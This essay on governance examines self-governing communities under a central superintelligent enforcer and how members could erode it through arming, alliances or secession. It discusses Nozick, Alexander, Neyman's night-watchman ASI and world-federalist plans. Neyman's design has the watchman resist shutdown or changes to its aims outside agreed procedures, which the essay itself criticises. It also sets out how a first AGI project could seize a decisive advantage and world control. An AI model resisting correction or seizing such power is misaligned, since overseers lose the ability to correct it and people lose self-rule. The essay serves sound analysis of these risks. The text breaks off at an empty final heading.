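# When self-governing communities arm against a central AI enforcer

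## What the design is and how members could undo it

A patchwork is a world of many self-governing communities, each living by its own values. A community might be a small settlement or as large as a present-day state. Nobody has to choose one way of life for everyone, which is the design's appeal. But some communities may attack others, or do something reckless that kills people far beyond their own borders. Several writers therefore add a central body, the enforcer, to stop members from attacking one another or causing catastrophe.

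In recent versions, the enforcer is either an artificial superintelligence (ASI) or an institution run by one. An ASI is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. These versions assume that researchers have solved the alignment problem, so the system reliably pursues the aims its builders intended. Even then, the order might not survive, because a ban on invasion holds only while the enforcer can beat whoever breaks it. Meanwhile, the communities can get richer, build their own AI, make alliances and fall out with the enforcer.

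### Many communities under one peacekeeper

The idea is older than its AI version. In *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Henry Ford, Buddha and some thirty others, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He did not believe it could, and concluded that utopia would have to consist of many utopias, voluntary communities that people found, join, alter and leave. Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, he added, nobody could work it out by thinking alone, so people would have to try many patterns and abandon the ones they disliked. The communities need not be liberal internally. One may restrict books or share all income equally, because its residents agreed to live that way.

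The state above them does very little. Nozick equates his framework with the minimal state, or night-watchman state, which protects people against violence and theft and leaves the rest to them. (Earlier in the book he argues that one protection agency would come to dominate a territory even if nobody planned it.)

He saw that not everyone would accept such an arrangement, and sorted utopians by how they treat people who disagree. Existential utopians want their pattern to exist somewhere, for those who choose it. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everybody. Imperialistic utopians would force everybody into one pattern, and they will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*, a commentary on the chapter, describes this last group as the authoritarians who already live and vote among everyone else.

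Nozick relied on superior force, not persuasion, to restrain the imperialists, who are the people most likely to wreck the framework. The central authority's main job is to stop some communities "invading and seizing others". It would also settle disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully, and enforce each individual's right to leave. He left open how much force this takes, writing only of an authority powerful enough to do its job. He also declined to say what form it should take or who should control it, since he had nothing to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. Finally, he refused to guess what the communities would be like after 150 years. That is reasonable for their customs but less so for their strength, because the authority's ability to do its job depends on how strong they are.

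Scott Alexander retold the idea as a story in the blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an uncharted archipelago and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives set up strict islands, libertarians set up unregulated ones, and people who want to lose weight set up one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff lounge. Then the wizard bans war. Every community contributes to a military under a united government, UniGov, and its only job is to crush anyone who tries to invade a neighbour.

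The word "only" does not last long. Alexander goes on to give UniGov these further tasks:

- It stops harm that spills over from one community to another. His example is carbon emissions, and he sends in the military if the polluter refuses to stop.
- It keeps out unwanted media. Each community decides how much contact it has with outside information, and no other community may force more on it.
- It guarantees freedom of movement. Anyone may walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov destroys a community that coerces people into staying.
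- It regulates child-rearing. Every child takes a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them.
- It taxes people who move in bad faith, such as parents who use a high-tax community's schools and then go home to avoid paying for anyone else's children.

Alexander still describes UniGov as doing very little, and compared with a modern state that is fair. But each addition addresses a real problem, which is a reason to doubt that an enforcer's remit would stay as narrow as its founders intended. The additions also give new people a grievance. A devout island that has no wish to invade anyone may object strongly to a compulsory class that tells its children how to leave. Alexander assumes this problem away. In what he calls his fantasy, nearly everyone is patriotic about the archipelago and most people are happy to pay its taxes. Without that assumption,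 some communities have a motive to arm, join forces or leave.

### What AI changes

An AI enforcer could be far stronger and better informed than any community under it, whereas human police and soldiers are about as clever as the people they police and cannot watch everything. In Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), for example, the enforcer warns a state preparing to invade that the attack will fail. If the state attacks anyway, the enforcer destroys its weapons without injuring anyone.

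But the members have access to the same technology, and Neyman considers other ASIs the biggest threat to the enforcer's ability to keep the peace. A small community's population used to roughly limit how dangerous it could become. If AI systems can design weapons, run factories and plan campaigns, a settlement of a few thousand people with enough computing hardware might be more dangerous than a large country without it.

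An enforcer has a decisive advantage when it would defeat any challenger with losses and damage it is willing to accept. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on settling other star systems, proposes giving an ASI enforcer such an advantage in every colony. The enforcer would probably have to monitor industrial build-up and the creation of new ASIs, but otherwise it would let the inhabitants govern themselves. The limit on losses and damage matters because an enforcer that could win only by devastating half the communities it exists to protect might reasonably decide not to fight, and a challenger who expected this could act as if the enforcer had already lost.

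One way to preserve the lead is to cap each member's capability. The cap can be absolute, which means a fixed ceiling, or relative, which means a fraction of the enforcer's own capability, so that members may grow as the enforcer grows. Neyman has something close to a relative cap in mind, since his enforcer keeps improving itself so that it can safely allow others to build more powerful AI.

### How members could undo it

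Members can weaken the enforcer's position in three ways. In a build-up, one community increases its AI and military capability until the enforcer can no longer stop it without unacceptable losses. In a combination, several communities that are individually harmless pool their capabilities. In a secession, a whole community leaves the enforcer's jurisdiction. It stops admitting inspectors, stops paying its share and no longer accepts the enforcer's rules as binding.

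All of these can happen while the enforcer behaves perfectly, unlike abuse, in which the enforcer exceeds its remit or somebody captures it for other ends. Abuse is the more familiar worry. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, asked who would voluntarily form Alexander's military and who would control it, and complained that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the enforcer would keep to its narrow code.

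Erosion and abuse reinforce each other, since a community that fears abuse has a reason to arm, and an enforcer that sees members arming has a reason to tighten control. They still need separate treatment because the remedies can conflict. Members left strong enough to resist a corrupt enforcer could also use that strength against an honest one.

Secession is easily confused with exit, which is an individual's departure from one community for another. In Alexander's example of exit, conservative Christians found an island called "Christiantopia", and one couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She goes to the UniGov embassy, and UniGov flies her to an island that suits her. Christiantopia loses one resident, but UniGov's authority over both islands is unchanged. Now suppose that the people of Christiantopia, angry about the embassy and the compulsory class, expel UniGov's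 staff, stop paying it taxes and declare that its laws no longer apply on their island. UniGov has lost a member, although nobody has moved. In a passage quoted in *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan similarly distinguishes emigrants, who move out of a state's reach, from secessionists, who try to remove themselves from its authority while staying where they are.

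The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* also distinguishes consensual from unilateral departures. Norway, for example, left Sweden by negotiated agreement in 1905. Unilateral secession, which goes ahead without the state's consent, is more common and more likely to bring large-scale violence. The encyclopedia also describes irredentist secession, in which the departing region merges with a neighbouring state instead of forming a new one. In a patchwork, that would be both a secession and a combination.

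Nozick and Alexander both promise exit, but neither offers a whole community a way out of the framework. The closest Nozick comes is a footnote in which different sections of a country try slightly different frameworks, with some common framework still covering them all. Both writers also concede that exit is harder than it sounds. Nozick grants that "leave if you don't like it" has less force once a person has spent much of a lifetime in a place and made friends there. Alexander observes that Americans rarely move to another country, or even another state, for its politics, because they have property, jobs and family where they are. The difficulty of moving makes secession more tempting, since it lets a discontented group change its government without giving up its home.

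### A worked example

Invented numbers make the routes easier to compare. Suppose the enforcer has 100 units of capability and each of ten communities has 8. Suppose also that allies' capabilities add up, that the side with more capability wins, and that communities outside the quarrel stay neutral. These assumptions are crude, since real allies coordinate badly, defenders may need fewer resources than attackers, and bystanders may well help the enforcer.

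A community with 8 units would have to grow more than twelvefold to defeat the enforcer, which has 100. All ten communities together have only 80, so they would lose even if they combined. The enforcer's lead over all ten may still not be a decisive advantage, because it would win the war but might not be willing to accept the losses.

If every community grows to 15 units while the enforcer stays at 100, one community alone still has no chance against it, but seven together have 105.

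| Units per community | All ten together | Smallest group that exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | none |
| 11 | 110 | ten |
| 12 | 120 | nine |
| 15 | 150 | seven |

The order becomes vulnerable once the average community has more than a tenth of the enforcer's capability, far less than any single community would need to look like a rival. An enforcer that compared itself with each community separately would detect no threat in any row of this table.

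Under a relative cap of 8 percent, ten communities can never add up to more than 80 percent of the enforcer, however fast everyone grows, but thirteen communities at the cap come to 104 percent. The number can rise because Nozick lets anyone start a new community, and Alexander's UniGov supplies a ship for doing so. A per-member cap therefore has to shrink as the number of members rises, or come with a limit on how many communities may build up to it. The second option restricts a freedom that the design exists to provide.

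The effect of secession depends on where the enforcer's 100 units come from. If the enforcer owns them outright, a departing community takes only its own 8, and the danger is what it may later build in secret. Alexander's military is different because the members pay for it. If each of the ten communities keeps 8 units and contributes another 10 to the enforcer, then after five departures the enforcer has 50 units and the departed communities have 40 in total. After a sixth, the enforcer has 40 and they have 48. Those six can then defeat the enforcer without building any new weapons, although all ten together, with 80 units, could not have beaten it at its full 100.

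An enforcer strong enough to keep the peace among all the members is also strong enough to take away their self-government. If it had 1,000 units, ten communities with 15 each could not overthrow it, and neither could any likely number of new ones. But those communities also could not resist it if it went beyond its remit. Alexander describes the same trade-off in the political theory of Thomas Hobbes, whose all-powerful king ends the war of all against all but creates a danger of tyranny. Forethought likewise accepts that its own enforcer may be incompatible with some people's ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy. An enforcer weak enough for the members to resist cannot reliably protect any of them from the rest. If it had only 50 units, seven of the original communities with 8 each could overthrow it and then do as they liked to the other three.

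## The view that the enforcer must stay supreme

Some writers accept an enforcer that its members could never resist, because they think a weaker one would fail at its main job of preventing war. If one community might beat the enforcer, its neighbours have to prepare for that, and their preparations give others a reason to arm. If everyone knows an attacker will lose, nobody gains by preparing an attack. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) quotes Bertrand Russell, who argued in the 1940s that wars would cease only when it became "evident beyond reasonable doubt" that the aggressor would lose.

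People who hold this view want the enforcer to have and keep a lead so large that nobody could mistake it. An enforcer that would win four wars out of five is not strong enough, since a desperate or overconfident community may still risk a war.

### The night watchman's duties

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposes that a leading country or a coalition of leading countries build an ASI whose only purpose is to keep the peace. He expects the arrival of the first ASI to be dangerous even if developers know how to align it. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could use it to make and release a virus. If one country is far ahead, its rivals might start a nuclear war to stop it from becoming unbeatable. The peacekeeping ASI could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that ends their race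 to ASI. Neyman wrote the proposal after a week at the research organisation Forethought, which has not endorsed it.

The watchman would stop large-scale violence, such as invasions, genocide and biological terrorism, and leave ordinary murders to the states. It has to watch the world closely enough to detect an attack in advance, which is easy for an army massing on a border and harder for a few people in a laboratory. Neyman guesses that an ASI could do this for the laboratory too without much difficulty. How intrusive the surveillance has to be depends on whether he is right. He also concedes that the founders may have to write exceptions into the ban on invasion. He would like the watchman to protect Taiwan, but China might refuse to sign without an exception that would leave Taiwan unprotected against invasion.

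The watchman also either stops any training run that might produce a rival ASI, or audits the new system to make sure it will not do anything the watchman would want to prevent. An audit might involve close supervision of the whole training process. A member could own an ASI as long as the watchman was satisfied that it posed no threat. This duty is the most important one for the question of build-up, because the watchman acts before the member has the capability, and stopping a rival ASI that already exists and can defend itself may mean a war.

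The watchman also resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the founders agreed on when they created it. This blocks a general or a company that tries to capture it, but also people who have found a real mistake in its instructions and cannot get it fixed through those procedures.

Finally, the watchman blocks early claims to space. Neyman imagines a treaty in 1700 that gave the other major powers parts of Canada and gave England the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks we should reject such a treaty today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. If Singapore now bought a similar claim and launched probes to settle it, the watchman would stop them. He admits that he has not worked out how space would open up later. Neyman does not mention it, but blocking these claims would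 also help keep the enforcer supreme, because a community with a star system's material and energy, far from any inspector, could build more than an enforcer confined to Earth.

The watchman should also prevent authoritarian governments from using AI to make themselves permanent and prevent extortion in negotiations between states, though these tasks fit its name less well. A reader who replied to Neyman's post objected that most bargaining involves some leverage, so a ban on underhanded tactics would be vague and unwelcome. Both tasks also bring the watchman closer to judging how communities live, which would reduce their autonomy somewhat. The case for supremacy does not depend on these tasks, because an enforcer can be unbeatable while enforcing only a few rules.

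### A ceiling that rises

Neyman proposes a form of relative cap, so that a ban on rival ASIs doesn't permanently limit everyone else's progress. The cap rises as the watchman improves itself or builds stronger and equally aligned successors.

Suppose the watchman can safely supervise systems with up to a tenth of its capability. If its capability is 100 units, it must stop anyone from building a system above 10. Once it reaches 1,000, it can allow systems of up to 100, the watchman's own starting capability. Neyman would let it fund this growth by earning resources in the world economy, within ethical limits.

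This answers the charge that the ceiling is fixed, but it doesn't help a member who objects to being permanently second, since the gap in the example grows from 90 units to 900. It also assumes that safety depends only on relative strength. A system of 100 units might start a plague faster than a watchman of 1,000 could contain it, even though the watchman would easily win a war against the system's owner. The watchman would then have to limit members to a smaller fraction of its own strength as everyone grew. Finally, the answer works only if the watchman can keep its lead by improving at least as fast as the members want to.

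### Who may change the rules

Neyman thinks there should be a way to amend the watchman's duties or retire it. This should be difficult, and he suggests requiring a consensus of the world's major powers. The rule should not name the United States or China, because they may not matter in a hundred years, and a treaty that named them would preserve their influence anyway. He compares this to living today under an old treaty that gave great power to the Vatican.

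But if the rule does not name the powers, it needs another way to decide who counts as one. If strength is the test, a community that wants a say in the watchman's future has a reason to become strong. The same problem affects one of his ideas for settling unclear cases, in which the watchman works out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power. Members would then gain from building up their power even if none of them planned to fight. His other suggestions avoid this problem. A court-like body of humans, AI systems or both could interpret the rules, or the watchman could simulate a chosen panel of people and do what they would agree on.

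A consensus rule also gives each major power a veto. The veto reassures a country that fears the others will turn the enforcer against it, but it lets one satisfied country preserve terms that all the others have come to regret.

Neyman designed the proposal for a world in which three things are true:

- Developers have learned to train AI systems that they can trust to be aligned.
- Takeoff is fast, so that the world goes from humans making most of the important decisions to ASI within a year or two.
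- The major powers can verify the training. They first agree on a document setting out the watchman's duties, and then check that its builders trained it on that document and hid no backdoor.

The argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff, because whoever builds the first ASI then has a large lead before anyone else can catch up. Verification might make that lead acceptable to the others. Neyman would settle for about half the trust he describes, and he sketches weaker versions for worlds that fall short, including separate American and Chinese watchmen that oversee each other. Another version relies on diplomacy, in case countries refuse to give the watchman enough resources to stop a major power by force. The watchman in that version would no longer be supreme, so it would not meet Russell's standard.

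He also suggests dividing the watchman into one system that decides what to do, another that checks whether the decision is within the watchman's remit, and a third that carries it out. The watchman can still be supreme over the members, because its parts can restrain one another and remain unbeatable together unless a member turns them against each other.

### Why ten per cent was too much

The demand for a supreme enforcer is much older than AI. Grenville Clark, who had advised the US Secretary of War, and the international lawyer Louis Sohn set it out in *World Peace through World Law* (1958; later editions 1960 and 1966). According to Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, they wanted to amend the United Nations Charter so that countries would disarm in steps over ten years, until only a new World Peace Force had arms. The plan would also make an elected General Assembly responsible for peace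 and abolish the Security Council, along with its vetoes.

Clark and Sohn, quoted in Yunker's *New Thinking on an Old Dream* (2015), thought that reducing national armies would not be enough. If countries kept substantial armaments, "even if only ten per cent of the armaments of 1960", it would be impracticable, they thought, to maintain a world police force strong enough to deal with aggression or revolt. They added that merely reducing weapons of mass destruction would not remove the fear of them. Yunker himself favours a much weaker world government.

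Lopez-Claros and colleagues adapted the plan in 2020 with their own troop numbers, which help to test the claim. They proposed a standing force of 600,000 to 1,200,000 volunteers, plus a reserve of up to 2,400,000. At its largest, the standing force would equal slightly more than 6 percent of the world's active military personnel in 2018. If every country kept a tenth of its soldiers, the national armies together would outnumber that force by roughly five to three. Calling up the whole reserve would triple the force, and it would then outnumber the national armies if the reservists arrived in time.

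The tenth of its forces that any one country kept would not come close to those numbers. So the ten per cent claim holds only if many countries revolt together, or if they keep weapons that matter more than soldiers do. The second possibility is serious because the 2020 force would have no nuclear weapons, so a country that had hidden a few might deter it. ASI may be a more extreme case, since a member that gave up 90 per cent of its tanks but kept one very capable AI system would hardly have disarmed.

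Clark and Sohn worried that the force might be captured, as well as that it might be too weak. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), which grew out of a study for the US government's disarmament agency, summarises their safeguards. No country could supply more than 3 percent of the force. Nationals of the twelve most populous countries, among them China, the Soviet Union, India and the United States, could not serve in its top command, and the force could not have bases in those countries. Its main bases would be on easily defended islands or peninsulas, and Sohn later suggested sites such as Iceland, Malta and Zanzibar.

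The article is scathing about these rules, which would make militarily important regions unimportant and unimportant ones important. Its author found no evidence that this could work. The author also finds it odd that a supposedly supreme force should need easily defended islands, and prefers Thomas Schelling's idea of stationing it inside the large industrial countries. The objection to islands is fair, but a base inside a great power is easier for that power to seize.

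Lopez-Claros and colleagues argue more convincingly that a supreme force has to be safe from any state that withholds what it needs. They therefore reject a suggestion from some readers of their draft that states keep their arms factories and run them as agents of the world body. Instead, they give the force its own factories and spread its bases and stocks over 11 to 20 regions so that nobody gains much by seizing one. Neyman's watchman, which earns its own income, would likewise lose none when a member seceded.

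Giuseppe Borgese took the same position in *Foundations of the World Republic* (1953), after serving as secretary of a committee that drafted a world constitution. In a passage that Yunker quotes, he warned that a world republic "defective in power" would disintegrate as Rome did, or would exist only in name from the start, like the League of Nations. He therefore argued that it needed a monopoly of weapons and enough force to put down insurrection and secession. Rome is weaker evidence than he suggests, since breaking up can itself cause an empire to lose power.

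Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, had a narrower idea that is closer to the night watchman. In 1945 he proposed giving a United Nations air force 25 atomic bombs, divided among five bases, and forbidding every country to make its own (Musto 2020, *Atoms for Police*). The force would be supreme because only it would have the decisive weapon. Critics immediately saw the danger in this. George Fielding Eliot, a retired general, observed that about 5,000 men would hold the power of life and death over everyone else, and asked who would guard them.

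### One project on top

Clark, Sohn and Borgese had to persuade governments to create a supreme body. With AI, one might emerge without their agreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. The night watchman can prevent threats to its supremacy but is supposed to do without most of the control over its domain, although deciding who may claim space comes close to allocating territory.

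Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, could turn into a world government. The project has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough, artificial superintelligence (ASI) follows quickly, and the board controls that too. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building ASI, after which others would regain power only if the project chose to give it back.

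Forethought calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. An enforcer needs less than that to have a decisive advantage. The argument also depends on AI progress being very fast, sustained and concentrated in one project, which the note treats as something nobody can yet rule out. Other countries might keep the balance by threatening war or withholding chipmaking parts until the leader shared its model.

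Since supremacy might come anyway, Forethought tentatively prefers that it go to a coalition of democratic governments, under rules that expire and must be renegotiated. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted to avoid giving small countries disproportionate power. Without fixed shares, a country with advanced technology could multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote the rest. Fixed shares also remove one incentive to build up power, which Neyman's power-weighted bargain would create, but they may eventually bear little relation to each country's population.

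MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of the same note, illustrate the benefit of a coalition with a simple model. Suppose each leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. The risk is 20 percent with one leader in charge, but 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, if four leaders would all have to conspire. This assumes the four chances are independent. One commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, replied that citizens might start voting in national elections to gain control of the world body, so that the member countries' elections became a single political contest. If the same movement could win in all four countries, the risk would be much closer to 20 percent.

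The coalition would also leave out some powerful countries. MacAskill and Hadshar's list of eight likely members includes the United States, Japan and Germany, but not China, whose consent is central to Neyman's plan. Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the model or attack the project before it becomes supreme.

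### Giving up war as a last resort

One reader of Neyman's post doubted that any major nation would surrender the right to invade as a last resort, even to prevent a rogue superintelligence, if that meant giving up much of its present power.

The post contains something like a reply, based on the US Constitution. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and whether each state should have equal representation. They compromised because union was strongly in their common interest, and a wide range of deals was better for them than no union. Neyman expects the major powers to be in a similar position, with AI systems to help them find terms.

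The example of the US Constitution shows that governments will give up a good deal of power when the alternative is bad enough, but not that they will give up war for good. The states kept their militias, and in 1860 and 1861 eleven of them left the Union and raised armies against it. A night watchman would have destroyed those armies' weapons, so governments that set one up would be making a far less reversible commitment than the framers did. The framers' compromise on the slave trade also came at the expense of people who had no say in it, and a carve-out for Taiwan might do the same.

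Attempts to put military force under international control are a closer comparison, and they are discouraging. Musto recounts that the Truman administration rejected Stassen's plan partly because it wanted to keep the American monopoly on the bomb. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text, the McCloy-Zorin agreement, that called for general disarmament and a United Nations peace force, but they never handed over their weapons. Baratta blames this failure on the insecurity and nationalism of a world without order, and on the crises that followed, beginning with Cuba.

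Another reply to Neyman is that what each side can get from a negotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail. Today, that may be war. If the watchman bans war, there has to be another fallback, which on Earth might be existing property rights. Nobody has such rights in space, so the founders would need to decide what happens there if countries never agree. A power that expected to do better under the present system could refuse to sign. The watchman is appealing because it postpones the hardest questions until people are wiser, but the founders might have to settle this one first.

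Fast takeoff strengthens Neyman's case here. A country that expects a rival to build ASI first gives up little by renouncing war, because its army may soon be useless. The leading country gives up much more, as the United States would have in 1945. The two sides are therefore most likely to agree while neither knows who will win the race.

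## The view that members should keep arms and a right to leave

A government that will not give up war for good might still join an order that let it keep its army and leave when it wished. Some writers think such an order would be better anyway. They want a central body with its own laws and forces, but one too weak to defeat all its members combined. They worry more about what an unbeatable centre might do to disarmed members than about the danger from armed members, which worried Clark and Sohn most.

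### A federation that members can leave

Yunker, an economist, places possible world governments on a scale from weak to strong. The United Nations is near the weak end. A world state with as much power over countries as the US federal government has over the states is at the strong end. Most plans from the 1940s are close to the strong end. In 1947, for example, a congress of world federalists at Montreux, Switzerland, called on countries to disarm, keeping only what they needed for internal policing. The congress did not say whether a country could withdraw later, but Yunker thinks this hardly mattered, since a right to withdraw means little to a country with no armed forces to back it up.

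His own design, the Federal Union of Democratic Nations, is in the middle of the scale. It would have an elected legislature, a court, the power to tax, and a standing force with nuclear weapons, about the size of France's or the United Kingdom's. But every member would have a permanent right to withdraw peacefully whenever it chose, and to keep whatever forces and weapons it thought necessary, including nuclear ones.

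He calls these rights the "practical guarantors" of a member's other rights. He worries that the poorer countries, which have most of the world's people, could win a majority in the world legislature and vote to tax the rich countries heavily to pay for a global welfare state. Under Clark and Sohn's plan, a rich country that objected could not legally leave, and if it tried anyway, it would have no army to resist the world police. A constitutional limit on taxes would help only as long as the majority respected it. In the Federal Union, the rich country could leave, and the legislators, knowing this, might drop the tax.

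A right to leave also protects members against abuses that nobody foresaw, because a member can leave without proving that the Union broke a particular rule. The right to arms lets members defend their right to leave.

Yunker doesn't want members to threaten to leave over every budget, so he adds a rule that each bill needs a majority, perhaps 60 percent, on two counts. One weights each representative's vote by the population of their district, and the other by the revenue the district pays. A bloc with 75 percent of the people and 30 percent of the revenue would win the first count and lose the second. The rule could cause deadlock, and Yunker admits that nobody can know in advance how much the Union would achieve.

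The members' forces and the Union's own would wear the same uniform, use similar weapons and formally belong to a single Union Security Force. A member's troops would therefore add to the Union's strength while also serving as the member's insurance against the Union.

A state, in the usual sense, has unchallengeable force within its territory and is determined to keep all of it. The Federal Union would meet neither condition. Yunker proposes a looser definition, in which a state needs enough force to keep the peace inside its borders and command respect outside them, and tries to hold its territory by all means "short of civil war". Under this definition, the Union's leaders could argue and bargain with a departing member but not fight it. Some existing states already treat some of their regions this way. Britain, for instance, let Scotland vote on independence in 2014.

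These rights would also make countries more willing to join the Union. Yunker recalls that during the Cold War, the American scholar Kenneth Waltz feared the Soviet Union would try to take over a world government, while the Soviet writer E. A. Korovin feared a hostile majority would use a world parliament to dictate to everyone else. Both fears are much less serious if a country can leave with its army intact.

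### Madison's count of soldiers

The idea that armed members can restrain a central authority was already familiar in the eighteenth century. In January 1788, while Americans were debating whether to adopt the Constitution, James Madison tried in *Federalist No. 46* to reassure readers who feared that the new federal government would absorb the states. He thought this very unlikely, but asked what would happen if the federal government raised the largest army it could and turned it on the states.

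By the best estimates Madison knew, no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population in a standing army, or one in twenty-five of those able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. A militia of nearly half a million citizens would oppose them, about seventeen to twenty times their number, and Madison doubted that regular troops could ever conquer it. An average state would have had a thirteenth of the militia, or about 38,000 men, which is more than the whole federal army, though the states varied greatly in size and regulars fight better than militiamen.

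Madison relied on organisation as well as numbers. He thought armed citizens in Europe might fail to overthrow their kings because they had nobody to organise them, whereas Americans had state governments that they trusted and that appointed the militia's officers. He also expected federal aggression against the states to alarm all of them at once, so that "every government would espouse the common cause".

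That last expectation failed in 1861. The states disagreed about slavery and secession, and President Lincoln called on those that remained loyal for 75,000 militiamen to put down the rebellion. State militias, which Madison had counted on to resist the federal government, helped it defeat the seceding states.

AI threatens the first part of his argument as well. A country can keep only so many soldiers because other people have to feed and equip them. An enforcer with factories that build its robots and drones would have no such limit, and could outgrow the members' forces without recruiting anyone. A right to keep arms would then protect the members only if their arms grew as fast as the enforcer's. Madison's argument therefore needs a limit on the centre's forces as well as a right for members to keep arms. Yunker's Union would limit its forces to roughly the size of the French or British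 forces, but it is hard to see how such a limit could apply to a night watchman that must keep improving itself to do its job.

### Restraint without a supreme power

The political scientist Daniel Deudney (1995), in *The Philadelphian system*, treats the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as a third kind of order, distinct from both a full state and a collection of independent states. The federal government had no monopoly of legitimate violence, but the members had given up too much of their freedom of action to count as independent. Deudney calls such an order a "negarchy", in which the parts restrain one another and so avoid both anarchy, where countries have no authority above them, and hierarchy, where a ruler governs subjects.

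The case for this view starts from the claim that people need protection from both attack by other states and despotism at home. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), in a review of Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, explains that the restraints that protect them can come from physical conditions, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, or can be built by people. Technology removes many of the natural restraints. A mountain range does not stop a missile, so people who once relied on geography need institutions to protect them.

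The American example is only partly reassuring. Law & Liberty quotes a harsher description by the political scientist David Hendrickson, who called the nineteenth-century Union "a raging state system, disguised by the forms of a constitution". In his view, skilful diplomacy repeatedly saved it from disaster. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the claim that such a system could work between countries. The American system lasted more than seventy years, longer than many states do, before a civil war ended it.

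Deudney also differs from Yunker on weapons. In a passage from *Bounding Power* that Yunker quotes, Deudney would keep the existing states and add a system to contain and restrain nuclear arms, instead of handing those arms to a world state. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), he describes the school of thought that countries must eliminate nuclear weapons as completely as possible. Some members want a world state to do this and others reject one for fear of despotism, but none would accept a permanent right to nuclear arms.

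Two of this school's reasons apply directly to a patchwork. The first is that cults, gangs or revolutionaries might get hold of a government's weapons. The second is that building and maintaining a nuclear arsenal has made governments more secretive, more despotic and less answerable to voters. A community that arms itself to stay free of the enforcer might therefore become less free internally, with a few commanders in control of its most powerful AI.

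Countries can restrain a weapon without abolishing it. According to Deudney, arms control treaties have mostly limited missiles, bombers and the places where countries may deploy them, rather than the warheads, with the aim of making the weapons slower to use. He also reports Jonathan Schell's idea that deterrence would survive without weapons, because countries would still know how to build them. An AI version might let communities keep their computing hardware and expertise but forbid them to train or run the most dangerous systems. They could then rearm if the enforcer became a tyrant, though this would take time. A community that wanted to attack its neighbours could rearm in the same way, so the neighbours' safety would depend heavily on how soon others noticed and how quickly they could respond.

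Technical progress also weakens these arrangements. Deudney observes that new inventions constantly threaten to make each hard-won treaty obsolete, and AI could bring those inventions much sooner. Inoguchi's more basic complaint is that *Bounding Power* does not make clear how the world would reach the order it proposes. He asks how anyone would persuade nuclear powers to disarm, and warns that tolerating the spread of nuclear weapons encourages more countries to acquire them.

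### Splitting up the enforcer

Another way to avoid a supreme centre is to divide its forces. In a passage from *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) that Yunker quotes, Luis Cabrera suggests dispersing them among large regions. Each region would respond to violence within its borders and help elsewhere when necessary. A global body might keep a smaller force to help the regions against an aggressive state or a region that tried to expand.

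Some invented numbers show why this is attractive. Suppose the global force has 40 units of capability, each of five regions has 20, allies' strength adds up, and the stronger side wins. If the centre becomes tyrannical, the regions can defeat it by 100 to 40. If one region attacks others, the centre and the other four regions can defeat it by 120 to 20. Even three aggressor regions would lose by 80 to 60 if the other two sided with the centre, but they would win by 60 to 40 if those two stayed neutral. So the design can restrain both the centre and the members, but only if the bystanders correctly judge who is at fault and risk their own forces.

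Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes, as a fallback, building two watchmen if the world has too little trust to build one. The Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American watchman would oversee everyone else, including China. Each country would be overseen by its rival's system but would know that its own system had the same power over the rival.

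Neyman leaves open what happens when the American and Chinese watchmen disagree. If China prepared to invade Taiwan, the American watchman might try to prevent it, and the Chinese watchman might try to stop the American one. He compares this to settling unclear cases under a single watchman, but uncertainty is much safer with one watchman than with two. A single watchman can hold everybody back until a court rules, whereas two watchmen with their own forces may fight, or block each other while the invasion goes ahead.

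One reader of Neyman's post preferred to give several watchmen completely separate jurisdictions. People could then move to whichever watchman suited them, so they could leave an enforcer as well as a community. The reader thought war between jurisdictions unlikely because each would have a watchman to defend it. Some watchmen would allow more AI development than others, or let settlers leave for space, and the reader saw this leniency as an advantage because it would prevent a global tyranny.

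For most laws, there is good reason to have several jurisdictions, since a region with foolish taxes mainly harms itself. But if one region allows work that could start a worldwide plague, people elsewhere are only as safe as the laxest enforcer makes them. With a single global enforcer, though, a mistake in its instructions would affect everyone at once.

Another reader imagined a "Guardian Council", a team of AI systems and human overseers set up by the major powers. Each founder would be tempted to evade the council and seek a decisive advantage, so the council would have to watch them all constantly. The reader did not expect the arrangement to be stable for long, though it might be a step towards something better.

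### Who protects the weak members?

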